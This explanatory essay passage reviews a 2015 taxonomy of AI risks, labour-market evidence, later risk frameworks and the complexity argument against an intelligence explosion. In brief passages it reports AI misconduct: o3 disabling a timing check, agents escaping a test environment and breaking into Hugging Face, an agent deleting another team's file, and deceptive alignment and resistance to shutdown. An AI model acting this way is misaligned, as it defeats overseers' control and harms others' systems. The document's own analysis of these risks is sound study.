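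Uber adopted parts of both approaches when it resumed testing in December 2018. It left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, gradually removed the one-second pause, and let its own software brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the supervisor if they looked away from the road for several seconds.

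## Socioeconomic effects: jobs, wages and who gains

Socioeconomic effects are the fifth class of risk in the October article, and the only one in which systems that work as intended can cause harm. For example, a driverless taxi that brakes in time, resists hackers and takes people where they want to go can still put taxi drivers out of work.

Dietterich and Horvitz worried about what increasingly capable automation would do to jobs and the distribution of wealth. They wrote that several lines of evidence suggested AI-based automation was already "at least partially responsible" for the growing gap between GDP per person and median wages. They did not describe this evidence, and the only work they cited on the subject was *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT.

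In the video from Communications of the ACM, Dietterich also asked whether "a very small fraction of the population" would control the AI systems and take all the financial benefit.

### How large the wage gap was

GDP per person and median wages are awkward to compare, because GDP per person also rises when more people take jobs or work longer hours. Economists usually compare hourly pay with productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour. A month before the October article, the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker’s Pay* gave these figures for the United States, all adjusted for inflation:

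| Measure | Growth, 1973–2014 |
|---|---|
| Net productivity | 72.2% |
| Average hourly pay, adjusted by output prices | 63.3% |
| Average hourly pay, adjusted by consumer prices | 42.5% |
| Median hourly pay, adjusted by consumer prices | 8.7% |

"Net" productivity leaves out the output that only replaces worn-out equipment, since nobody can receive that as income. "Pay" includes benefits such as health insurance. If the median worker's pay had kept up with productivity, it would have been 58% higher in 2014 than it was. That ratio is the product of the steps between the rows:

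172.2/108.7 = (172.2/163.3) × (163.3/142.5) × (142.5/108.7), or about 1.58 = 1.05 × 1.15 × 1.31.

The 1.05 reflects income that shifted from workers to the owners of capital, and the 1.15 comes from the choice of price index. The largest, 1.31, reflects inequality among workers, because high earners made the average grow faster than the median. The institute put their shares of the gap at 11.5%, 29.6% and 58.9%, respectively.

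The price index matters because workers don't buy the same things that the economy makes. Suppose a factory's workers make 10 computers a week that sell for $1,000 each, and some years later make 20 that sell for $500 each. Their productivity has doubled, but the factory still takes in $10,000 a week and has no extra money for wages. Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics saw this pattern when they studied 183 industries from 1987 to 2015 (Brill, Holman and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap*). When they adjusted pay for consumer prices, productivity grew faster than pay in 83% of the industries. When they used each industry's own output prices instead, the gap shrank in 87% of those industries. The widest gaps had been in industries such as computer and semiconductor manufacturing.

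Including benefits makes less difference. The median worker's wages alone grew by 0.09% a year, against 0.20% with benefits included, so taking "wages" literally in the October article makes the gap slightly wider than the table shows. The institute had to assume that benefits grew in step with wages for typical workers, as they did across the economy. If better-paid workers got most of the improvement in benefits, even 8.7% is too high.

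Some critics thought the whole gap between pay and productivity came from comparing the wrong data. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Workers' Compensation* cited the economist Martin Feldstein for this view. Robert Lawrence of Harvard compared average pay with net productivity, using a single price index for both, and found that pay had kept up until the Great Recession. CEPR (2015), a left-leaning research centre, accepted his figures and concluded that money had moved between workers, from factory workers and retail clerks to doctors, bankers and chief executives. An average cannot show how the middle worker fared, and Dietterich and Horvitz wrote about the median, which had fallen far behind.

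### Whether AI was a cause

The cause is much harder to establish. Economists had proposed technology, education, globalisation, weaker labour institutions and the market power of large firms as causes. The Economic Policy Institute mainly blamed policy choices that gave the wealthy more bargaining power.

Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, tested whether technical progress explains the gap between productivity and typical workers' pay. If it does, the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster. They found no such link for the gap between average and median pay, and little sign of one for labour's share of income except after 2000. When productivity growth was one percentage point higher, median pay growth was between 0.7 and 1 point higher. Productivity growth apparently still raised ordinary workers' pay, while something else held it down.

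This is evidence against technology as the main cause, but the October article claimed only that technology was a partial cause. The test could also miss a technology that shifts income from one group of workers to another without raising productivity much.

Timing is a more serious problem for a claim about AI in particular. On the institute's figures, about three fifths of the gap between productivity and median pay had opened by 2000, and about nine tenths by 2010 (measured in logarithms). Few firms used AI even years later. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed a government survey sent to 850,000 firms. In 2017, just under 6% of firms were using or testing machine learning, machine vision or any of three other AI-related technologies. Large firms were the most likely to do so, so the figure rises to 18% when weighted by employment. Only 2.2% of firms used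 AI in more than a quarter of their production.

In *AI and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues looked for AI's effects in nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 onwards. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI advertised more AI jobs and cut back on other hiring. Across whole occupations and industries, however, exposure to AI had no discernible relationship with growth in employment or wages.

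AI therefore probably explains very little of the gap that existed in 2015, unless "AI-based automation" means most of what computers do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were making an argument about digital technology in general. In *The Great Decoupling*, a 2015 Harvard Business Review interview with the two, Brynjolfsson described how they had compared GDP per person and productivity with jobs and median household income. *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, an earlier Christian Science Monitor opinion piece on the same "decoupling", granted that taxes, policy and offshoring mattered, but stressed the growing power of computers and robots. Russell and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that experts disagreed about how to tell AI's effects from those of other information technology. Dietterich and Horvitz did not draw the distinction. Their wording is also very weak, since "at least partially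 responsible" would be true if AI accounted for 1% of the gap.

Dietterich's worry about owners fits the years from 2000 to 2014 better than the earlier period. The shift of income from workers to capital explains little of the gap since 1973, but it explains 38.8% of the gap's growth between 2000 and 2014. That percentage may be too low, because the official data count executives' stock options as pay. The figures do not show that AI caused the shift.

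### Forecasts of mass job loss

The best-known forecast of the period was in *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each requires. The 47% is the share of American workers in occupations that the model gave more than a 70% chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be able to do and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs.

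Others repeated the figure with less caution. In 2017 Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin wrote in Communications of the ACM that, according to various reports, automation could eliminate "up to 50%" of jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden over the next few decades. They dismissed superintelligence as a remote possibility and called job loss the "very real and substantive threat" from AI. They thought the threat now extended to accountants and to medical and legal consultants, and that governments had no plausible plan for the upheaval.

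Dubhashi and Lappin considered the usual objection that new technologies create jobs as well as destroy them, as when unemployed farm workers found work in factories. They answered with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, which affects many parts of the economy at once, so displaced workers may have no untouched industry to move to. This suggests that the past may be a poor guide, but it is not an estimate of how many jobs would be lost or when.

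Forecasts were no closer to agreement a decade later. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

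### Young workers in exposed jobs

Mass job loss had not happened by the middle of 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could help automate. These figures probably overstate growth, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout.

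Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

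This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, with little sign that more of them were leaving their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no comparable gap. This counts against explanations that should affect everyone in an occupation but does not rule them out, since a struggling firm may stop recruiting long before it dismisses experienced staff.

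Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. The two groups had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

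The most direct challenge comes from a Danish study. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as software development, customer support and journalism. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these had changed for chatbot users and non-users since before chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2%.

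Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had declined in exposed Danish occupations, much as in the United States. But the decline was just as large at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. If chatbots were replacing young staff, the decline should have been steeper where employers encouraged chatbot use.

This is strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years, but the records end in December 2024, before most of the improvement in AI agents that can carry out whole tasks. The comparison could also miss effects that spread between firms. An employer that has not adopted AI may still put off hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers.

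*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that US unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, particularly among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs faster. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly reported that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

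Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that their unemployment might be the highest in years. Fairlie and Wu found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

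These results conflict less than they seem to. New graduates include nurses and teachers as well as programmers, so a problem in some occupations may barely change their overall unemployment rate. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed, and so would not appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures. The evidence fits a real but narrow decline in openings for young people in exposed occupations. AI is a plausible cause, though the Danish comparison is a good reason to doubt that it explains the early part.

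Enrolment in US computing programmes has recently fallen after years of rapid growth, seemingly because students expect worse job prospects. But students read the same headlines as everyone else, so their expectations may not be independent evidence of how AI is affecting jobs.

### A remedy outside computer science

Better engineering generally reduces the other four classes of risk. A self-driving car with fewer bugs hits fewer people, and one that interprets its passengers' requests correctly is less likely to drive dangerously fast when asked to hurry to the airport. But better engineering also makes a system a better substitute for a worker. Waymo still needs remote workers to assist its cars, and it will need fewer of them if the cars improve. Workers can lose their jobs this way without anyone making a mistake or intending harm, which is why some later writers call such risks structural.

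Dietterich and Horvitz looked to economic policies and programmes that would share the gains from AI broadly. They wanted computer scientists to work on the problem with economists and political scientists, but did not name a policy. Russell and colleagues listed options for study, including education reform, apprenticeships, infrastructure projects that employ many people, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income.

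Engineers may have more influence than this division of labour suggests. If AI caused the pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, it matters whether engineers design a product to do a task for people or to help them do it. Dietterich and Horvitz favoured systems that combine the talents of people and machines. But employers still decide how to use a product, and many will choose whatever costs less.

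Slowing automation would be a poor remedy if Stansbury and Summers are right that productivity growth still raises ordinary workers' pay. The choice among other policies depends on which harm occurs. Retraining can help a programmer who has lost their job, if employers are hiring for other work. It would do little about the concentration of ownership that Dietterich described, which would call for taxes on capital or wider ownership of the companies that run the AI systems.

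## What the five classes share and how other lists group them

Of the five classes on Dietterich and Horvitz's list, only bugs always involve a malfunction. The other four can do harm even when the AI works as designed.

| Class | Where the harm starts | Must the system malfunction? | Does harm grow with ability? | Who should fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | The designer's code, data or assumptions | Yes | Errors on a given task usually fall, but people then hand over riskier tasks | AI engineers |
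| Cybersecurity | An attacker | Only if the AI is the target | Yes, if the AI is the weapon | Security researchers, and whoever puts the AI in charge |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice | The instruction or the score | No | It can, because an abler system finds more ways to satisfy a bad objective | AI designers |
| Shared autonomy | The handover | No | It can, because people watch a reliable machine less closely | Designers of the machine and its alerts |
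| Socioeconomic impacts | The market | No | Yes, as machines become better substitutes for workers | Governments and economists, with computer scientists |

Looking for faults is therefore a poor way to find most of these risks. A tester who compared each system with its design would catch bugs and some attacks, but would find nothing wrong with the airport car or the autopilot on flight 006.

A remedy for one class of risk can also make another worse. A machine that stops to ask for directions hands part of the decision to a person, who may get it wrong, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus. The monitoring process that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed for bugs has the same weakness if it only alerts a person instead of stepping in itself. It also gives attackers another piece of software to break into. Dietterich and Horvitz called for more work on each class but did not discuss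 how the remedies might conflict.

### One crash, three classes

A single accident can belong to several classes. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 had a bug that discarded the record of her movements whenever the software reclassified her. The crash also fits the Sorcerer's Apprentice class, because the software followed Uber's instruction to pause for one second before emergency braking, even with a person in front of the car. Shared autonomy failed too, because the alert came too late for the supervisor to act.

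Each of these descriptions is correct, and each suggests a different fix. Uber later removed the pause and put a second person in the car, and neither change would have made the other unnecessary. Anyone who counts accidents by class therefore has to decide whether one crash can count three times. If it can't, the totals will depend partly on the rule used to choose a single class for each crash.

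Bugs and bad instructions are the hardest to tell apart. An engineer might call the one-second pause a software error, or say that the software correctly carried out a bad decision by Uber.

### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues had a vocabulary for this distinction. Their research agenda grew out of a conference in 2015 and became the basis of the open letter that Dietterich and Horvitz both signed. The two men also commented on the agenda, and its authors thanked them. It divides the computer science of making AI robust into four problems:

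- Verification: proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: making sure that a system that meets its requirements does not behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

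Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Suppose the room starts with 100 grams of dirt and the battery lasts for ten passes. A robot that cleans the room once and stops collects 100 grams, while one that empties its container onto the floor after each of the first nine passes collects 1,000 grams and leaves the floor no cleaner. A proof that the second robot collects the most dirt possible would be correct, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is, because then dumping the dirt would gain nothing.

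In general, a proof about an AI system has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ is what the designer assumes about the world and ψ is what the designer requires of the system. Even if the proof is valid, the system can do harm if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. For the LandShark, the robot with the paintball gun, a faulty tilt sensor would make φ false, and a rule that protects only the robot is a wrong ψ. A further proof can't rule out a wrong ψ, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

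Dietterich and Horvitz's classes fit this scheme fairly well. Their class of bugs covers verification failures and also false assumptions about the world, as when a system meets a situation its designer did not foresee. The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem is a wrong ψ. Cyberattacks come under security. Shared autonomy comes under control, where Russell and colleagues discuss how a car should hand over the driving to a person. Economic effects fall outside the four, under a separate heading.

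The agenda also covers topics that the October article leaves out. Russell and colleagues thought attackers would probably use AI. They also included legal and ethical questions about privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. On liability, they wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

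### The same headings for far more capable systems

In the second half of the agenda, Russell and colleagues return to verification, validity, security and control, this time for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They consider this worth doing as long as there is more than a negligible chance of such systems being built.

Verification becomes harder if a system can redesign itself. Ideally, the system would prove that each new version is safe before switching to it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that reasons within such a formal system therefore has no simple way to prove that a successor using the same rules is safe. Russell and colleagues did not know whether there was a way around this.

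Validity becomes harder to achieve because the requirements grow. Engineers can list what a vacuum cleaner should do, but a system that acts across many domains would need something like an entire body of law written as a utility function. Even the law would work badly if followed literally, since lawmakers rely on people to apply it flexibly. Russell and colleagues suggested that a system might instead infer people's preferences from their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They also expected capable systems trained on rewards to try to manipulate the reward signal. A decade later, METR observed o3 doing something similar when it disabled the step that made its timing accurate.

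In the security class, the attacker may be the AI system itself. Russell and colleagues proposed research on "containers" for AI that might behave badly outside them, and on defending against attacks from within. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which shows why such containers matter.

The meaning of "control" changes the most between the two halves of the agenda. In the first half, it means that a driver can take back the wheel. In the second, it means that people can switch off or repurpose a system that has a reason to stop them, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. The airport car had the same kind of reason to stop its passenger from braking. Acquiring resources, like staying on, is useful for many tasks. Russell and colleagues called systems without an incentive to resist being switched off or repurposed "corrigible" and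 thought that research on building them looked feasible.

The agenda does not extend economics and law to the long term, so only some of its topics cover both periods. It still differs greatly from the October article. There, Dietterich and Horvitz applied the five classes only to the near term and discussed superintelligence separately, although they had commented on the agenda, which connected the two.

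That arrangement lets a reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible accept all five classes and start work on them. It also separates very different problems that could be confused under the shared headings, such as a driver needing more time to take over and an engineer's system resisting shutdown.

In October, Dietterich and Horvitz treated many of the feared superintelligence scenarios as variations on bad instructions, which puts them under what Russell and colleagues call validity. But a designer who gets the objective wrong can still recover if control works, and these scenarios are frightening because the objective and control fail together. The October list has no class for a machine that resists correction. Shared autonomy comes closest, but the difficulty there is an unprepared person.

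### Where the five classes went

Three later lists show how the grouping changed. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, published in Communications of the ACM, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) named ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice. All four were leaders of the One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had proposed in 2014. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defined in detail the four areas of risk in Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The third list is in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Governments commissioned the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain.

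| October class | Horvitz and colleagues, 2024 | Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Safety, reliability, equity | Mistakes, or misalignment if the training is at fault | Reliability challenges |
| Cybersecurity | No heading | Mainly misuse | Cyberattacks |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice | No heading | Mainly misalignment | A cause of misalignment, discussed under loss of control |
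| Shared autonomy | Partly under jobs and "deep currents" | No heading | Partly under risks to human autonomy |
| Socioeconomic impacts | Jobs and economy | Structural risks | Labour market impacts |
| *Loss of control* | Named under catastrophic outcomes | Split between misalignment and structural risks | Its own heading |

### Ten priorities in 2024

Only about half of the ten priorities are risks. The others are ways of dealing with them, such as regulation, diplomacy and giving universities access to the data and computing power that companies have. Disinformation and "deep currents" (slow psychological and cultural effects, such as dependence on AI companions) are new headings. Cybersecurity is no longer a named risk, although malicious uses of AI come up under catastrophic outcomes.

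In 2024, Horvitz and colleagues included "irrevocable losses of human control" among the catastrophes to study, next to the use of AI to design fast-spreading pathogens, although loss of control did not have its own heading. The tone differs greatly from that of October 2015, when the near-term classes came first. They noted a growing divide between people who focus on the short term and those who focus on the long term, and called both "of critical importance". They also wanted laws to prevent the deployment of powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence, which is closer to the strict rule in the January 2015 statement than to the narrower one that replaced it in October.

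We can't conclude that Horvitz had changed his estimate of the danger. He was one of four authors, Dietterich was not among them, and they gave no probabilities. They also did not present the ten priorities as a ranking, so it means little that catastrophe comes tenth.

### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the kind of protection they need, which depends largely on who, if anyone, intends the harm:

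- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training, including a badly chosen reward, even if the system couldn't describe that cause. A mistake is harm whose cause lies in the system's surroundings. Their example is an AI that jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

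By this definition, an airport car trained only to save time is misaligned even if it doesn't know that passengers would object, because its reward is at fault. Gray Swan's agent that deleted another team's file is harder to classify. It made a mistake if nothing available to it showed that the file was in use, but it was misaligned if it had that information and its training led it to free up space anyway.

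Separating misalignment from mistakes is a useful way to divide the Sorcerer's Apprentice class, because better information prevents mistakes but does not correct a bad reward. Investigators could sort the failures in Tempe into the October classes from logs and video, but telling misalignment from a mistake can require knowing what is going on inside the model. Shah and colleagues describe research on reading models' internal workings as still "quite nascent".

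They do not claim that the four areas are separate or cover every risk. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers, which would also be misuse. Poisoned training data is also hard to classify, because a person intends the harm, as in misuse, but the resulting model's own training is at fault.

Shah and colleagues' plan does not cover the Tempe crash. It deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and it excludes crashes of self-driving cars because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen all the time. For everyday harms, they accept that developers can release a technology in stages and fix what goes wrong, but this approach fails if the first incident is a catastrophe.

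DeepMind's plan covers only very severe harms. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and structural risks because those need new norms and institutions more than technical work by an AI developer. Most of what Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to "focus intensively" on is therefore outside the plan's scope. The two positions are compatible, since the October article ranked work by likelihood and timing, while Shah and colleagues selected it by severity. But reading either list as a general ranking of AI risks would be misleading.

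Shah and colleagues' two exceptions for mistakes are military uses and AI that develops dangerous new technologies without recognising the danger. Both resemble the October article's examples of autonomous systems with access to dangerous resources. DeepMind's proposed protections include keeping AI out of such settings and using a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect, as the LandShark's monitor does.

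Loss of control counts as misalignment if an AI actively takes control, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over political and economic responsibilities to AI. Within misalignment, Shah and colleagues worry most about "deceptive alignment", in which a system pursues a long-term goal it knows people do not share, hides this during testing, and deliberately takes power away from people.

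Shah and colleagues, too, defer "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. Their plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2015 the fear of losing control of AI was mostly a fear of superintelligence, so people who doubted superintelligence could dismiss that fear. Shah and colleagues take loss of control seriously at a lower level of ability, so doubts about superintelligence are no longer enough to dismiss the risk.

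### Loss of control under its own heading

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest of the three to a consensus document. Its expert panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Dietterich, Russell and Conitzer, who between them worked on the October article, the 2015 agenda and the 2024 priorities, but the report does not necessarily represent their views.

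Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They include headings for biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and criminal uses of AI-generated content, which the October list does not have. Their section on cyberattacks is mostly about attackers who use AI and covers attacks on AI systems in a box at the end, which is almost the reverse of the treatment in 2015.

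The Sorcerer's Apprentice is also grouped differently, and no longer includes stories of superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues treat a badly specified goal as one way an AI can become misaligned, which makes loss of control more likely. They distinguish it from "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

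The coin example counts against the 2015 diagnosis, because the researchers had asked for the right thing. Training with the coin in one place did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to that spot", so it could be called a poor instruction. But to avoid poor instructions of this kind, people would have to rule out every wrong lesson that fits the examples, including those nobody has thought of. Telling a machine to interpret commands less literally would not help, because the agent was not following a command too literally.

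Concerns about shared autonomy are now mainly about its effects on people over months or years, and less about the seconds during a handover. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which, after several months of working with AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it, a problem that an earlier alert would not have solved.

Loss of control appears under malfunctions, next to reliability. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This definition is narrower than the October article's phrase "even temporary losses of control". An AI that escapes from a test and is easily shut down the next day would be a case for Dietterich and Horvitz to study, but would not meet Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definition.

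Such a loss would require an AI to have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the ability, using evidence published before December 2025. They wrote that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks, but by December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had done so on AISI's Zero Energy network. This result is evidence about ability, but it does not show that a model would attack anyone without instructions.

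The 2026 definition also leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really decide. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios under the heading of human autonomy. Horvitz allowed for a slow loss of control in his 2014 memo, but the October article has no class for it. The closest is again shared autonomy, except that the problem develops over years instead of seconds, and people still have the authority to take over but have lost the skill.

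## The argument that an intelligence explosion is improbable

In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz gave one technical reason to doubt that machines would design ever better machines until nobody could control them. They wrote that such a process "runs counter to" what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They made this argument in a single sentence and cited no work to support it. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had published no argument for its scepticism, so the low ranking of superintelligence depends heavily on that sentence. Dietterich explained the reasoning more fully in an essay the same year.

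### Problems that outgrow faster computers

Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a firm has n boxes of different weights and wants to divide them between two lorries so that both carry exactly the same load. Each box can go on either lorry, so there are 2ⁿ ways to load them. A computer that tries a billion loadings a second can try every loading of 30 boxes in about a second, but would need about 37 years for 60 boxes.

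Faster hardware helps very little. A computer twice as fast can try 2 × 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ loadings in the same time, so it can handle one more box. One a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more.

The lorry problem is one of many that computer scientists call NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose answers are quick to check, as this one's are by adding up the two loads. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the work grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and not exponentially. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

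A cleverer method can achieve far more than a faster computer, even if the work still grows exponentially. Suppose someone finds a shortcut that takes 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ. With the same computer and the same time, the number of boxes rises from n to m, where

1.1ᵐ = 2ⁿ, so m = n × ln(2)/ln(1.1) ≈ 7.3n.

A firm that could handle 30 boxes can now handle about 218. It would have had to double its computer's speed 188 times to get the same result from hardware. But each further doubling still adds only about seven boxes, so the next big gain requires another shortcut.

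The argument against an intelligence explosion is that a machine gains very little on problems of this kind by only building faster copies of itself, and can keep improving quickly only if it keeps finding shortcuts.

### Dietterich's four steps

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. He thought it suggested that researchers were piling up a substance, which he called "Smartonium", that would go off by itself once there was enough of it in one place. In his view an explosion could not happen by accident. Somebody would have to build a system that repeats four steps:

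1. It experiments on the world. Pure reasoning can extend knowledge in mathematics and parts of physics, but nearly all other science needs evidence, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider.
2. It discovers new "simplifying structures" that let it avoid the exponential cost of reasoning.
3. It uses these discoveries to design and build new algorithms and computing devices.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the same steps and produce more powerful "offspring".

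The box problem has a simplifying structure if every box weighs a whole number of kilograms up to 50. The 30 boxes then weigh at most 1,500 kg together. A program can take the boxes one at a time and keep a list of the total weights that the first lorry could be carrying. Many of the billion loadings give the same total, so the list never has more than 1,501 entries, and the program finishes in about 45,000 steps.

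Dietterich thought that experiments and automated design were clearly feasible and that some systems already did both. He wrote that we might hope the supply of shortcuts would run out, but that few computer scientists or electrical engineers would say their research had reached its limits. He concluded that with enough attempts "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

He called only the last step dangerous, and wrote that he knew of no system that had done it. He also wanted to intervene at that step, because he thought rules against the automated design of algorithms would be difficult to enforce, whereas "in practice it is easy to limit the resources" of a new system, as engineers do every day when they test one. He thought stories about a devious machine that talks people into giving it more resources were great science fiction.

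The fuller version of the argument makes a weaker mathematical case than the October article and relies more on human control. Complexity makes an explosion depend on repeated discoveries, but Dietterich expected discoveries to continue. In his essay, engineers prevent an explosion by keeping control of the resources.

In 2014 Dietterich had given a different technical reason. He told GiveWell that most intelligent systems cannot run indefinitely because their memory fills up, which would stop their abilities from growing exponentially. His example was CALO, an office assistant he had helped develop for DARPA in the 2000s, which could run for only about a week before its disks were full. He added that hardly anyone was studying how a machine should forget.

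That was a problem for CALO, but it is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion. A system that can redesign itself can presumably also redesign its memory, and a new generation doesn't need to inherit everything the last one stored. Language models already compress what they learn into a fixed number of parameters, however much text they are trained on.

### Hard problems and human ability

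NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case. The lorry problem is hard only when the weights have so many digits that hardly any two loadings have the same total. For 60 boxes, the weights would need about 20 digits, and no firm has ever recorded weights that precisely.

Intractability also refers to the difficulty of finding perfect answers. A loader dividing boxes between two lorries, who starts with the heaviest box and always puts the next one on the lighter lorry, will rarely get the loads exactly equal. But the heavier lorry will carry at most a sixth more than it would in the best possible division, which is good enough for most firms. Dietterich listed "finding optimal strategies in games" among the intractable problems, but chess programs beat every human player without having found an optimal strategy.

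The same is true of learning, which the October article named. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training even a three-unit neural network to fit its examples perfectly is NP-hard. Companies have since trained networks with billions of parameters, because an imperfect fit to ordinary data turned out to be very useful. Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, noted in his 2015 slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many AI researchers had moved away from neural networks and did not expect the success.

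The limits set by computational complexity apply to people as well. Nobody can solve the hardest 60-box problems by inspection, yet science has advanced. Complexity would keep machines near the human level only if human ability were already close to the limit of what can be computed in a reasonable time. No theorem shows that it is, and it would be a strange coincidence, since human brains run on about 20 watts and must be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal.

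None of this makes an intelligence explosion likely. Complexity theory could still be a good reason to expect each improvement to be harder than the last, but how much harder is an open question.

### Whether each gain pays for the next

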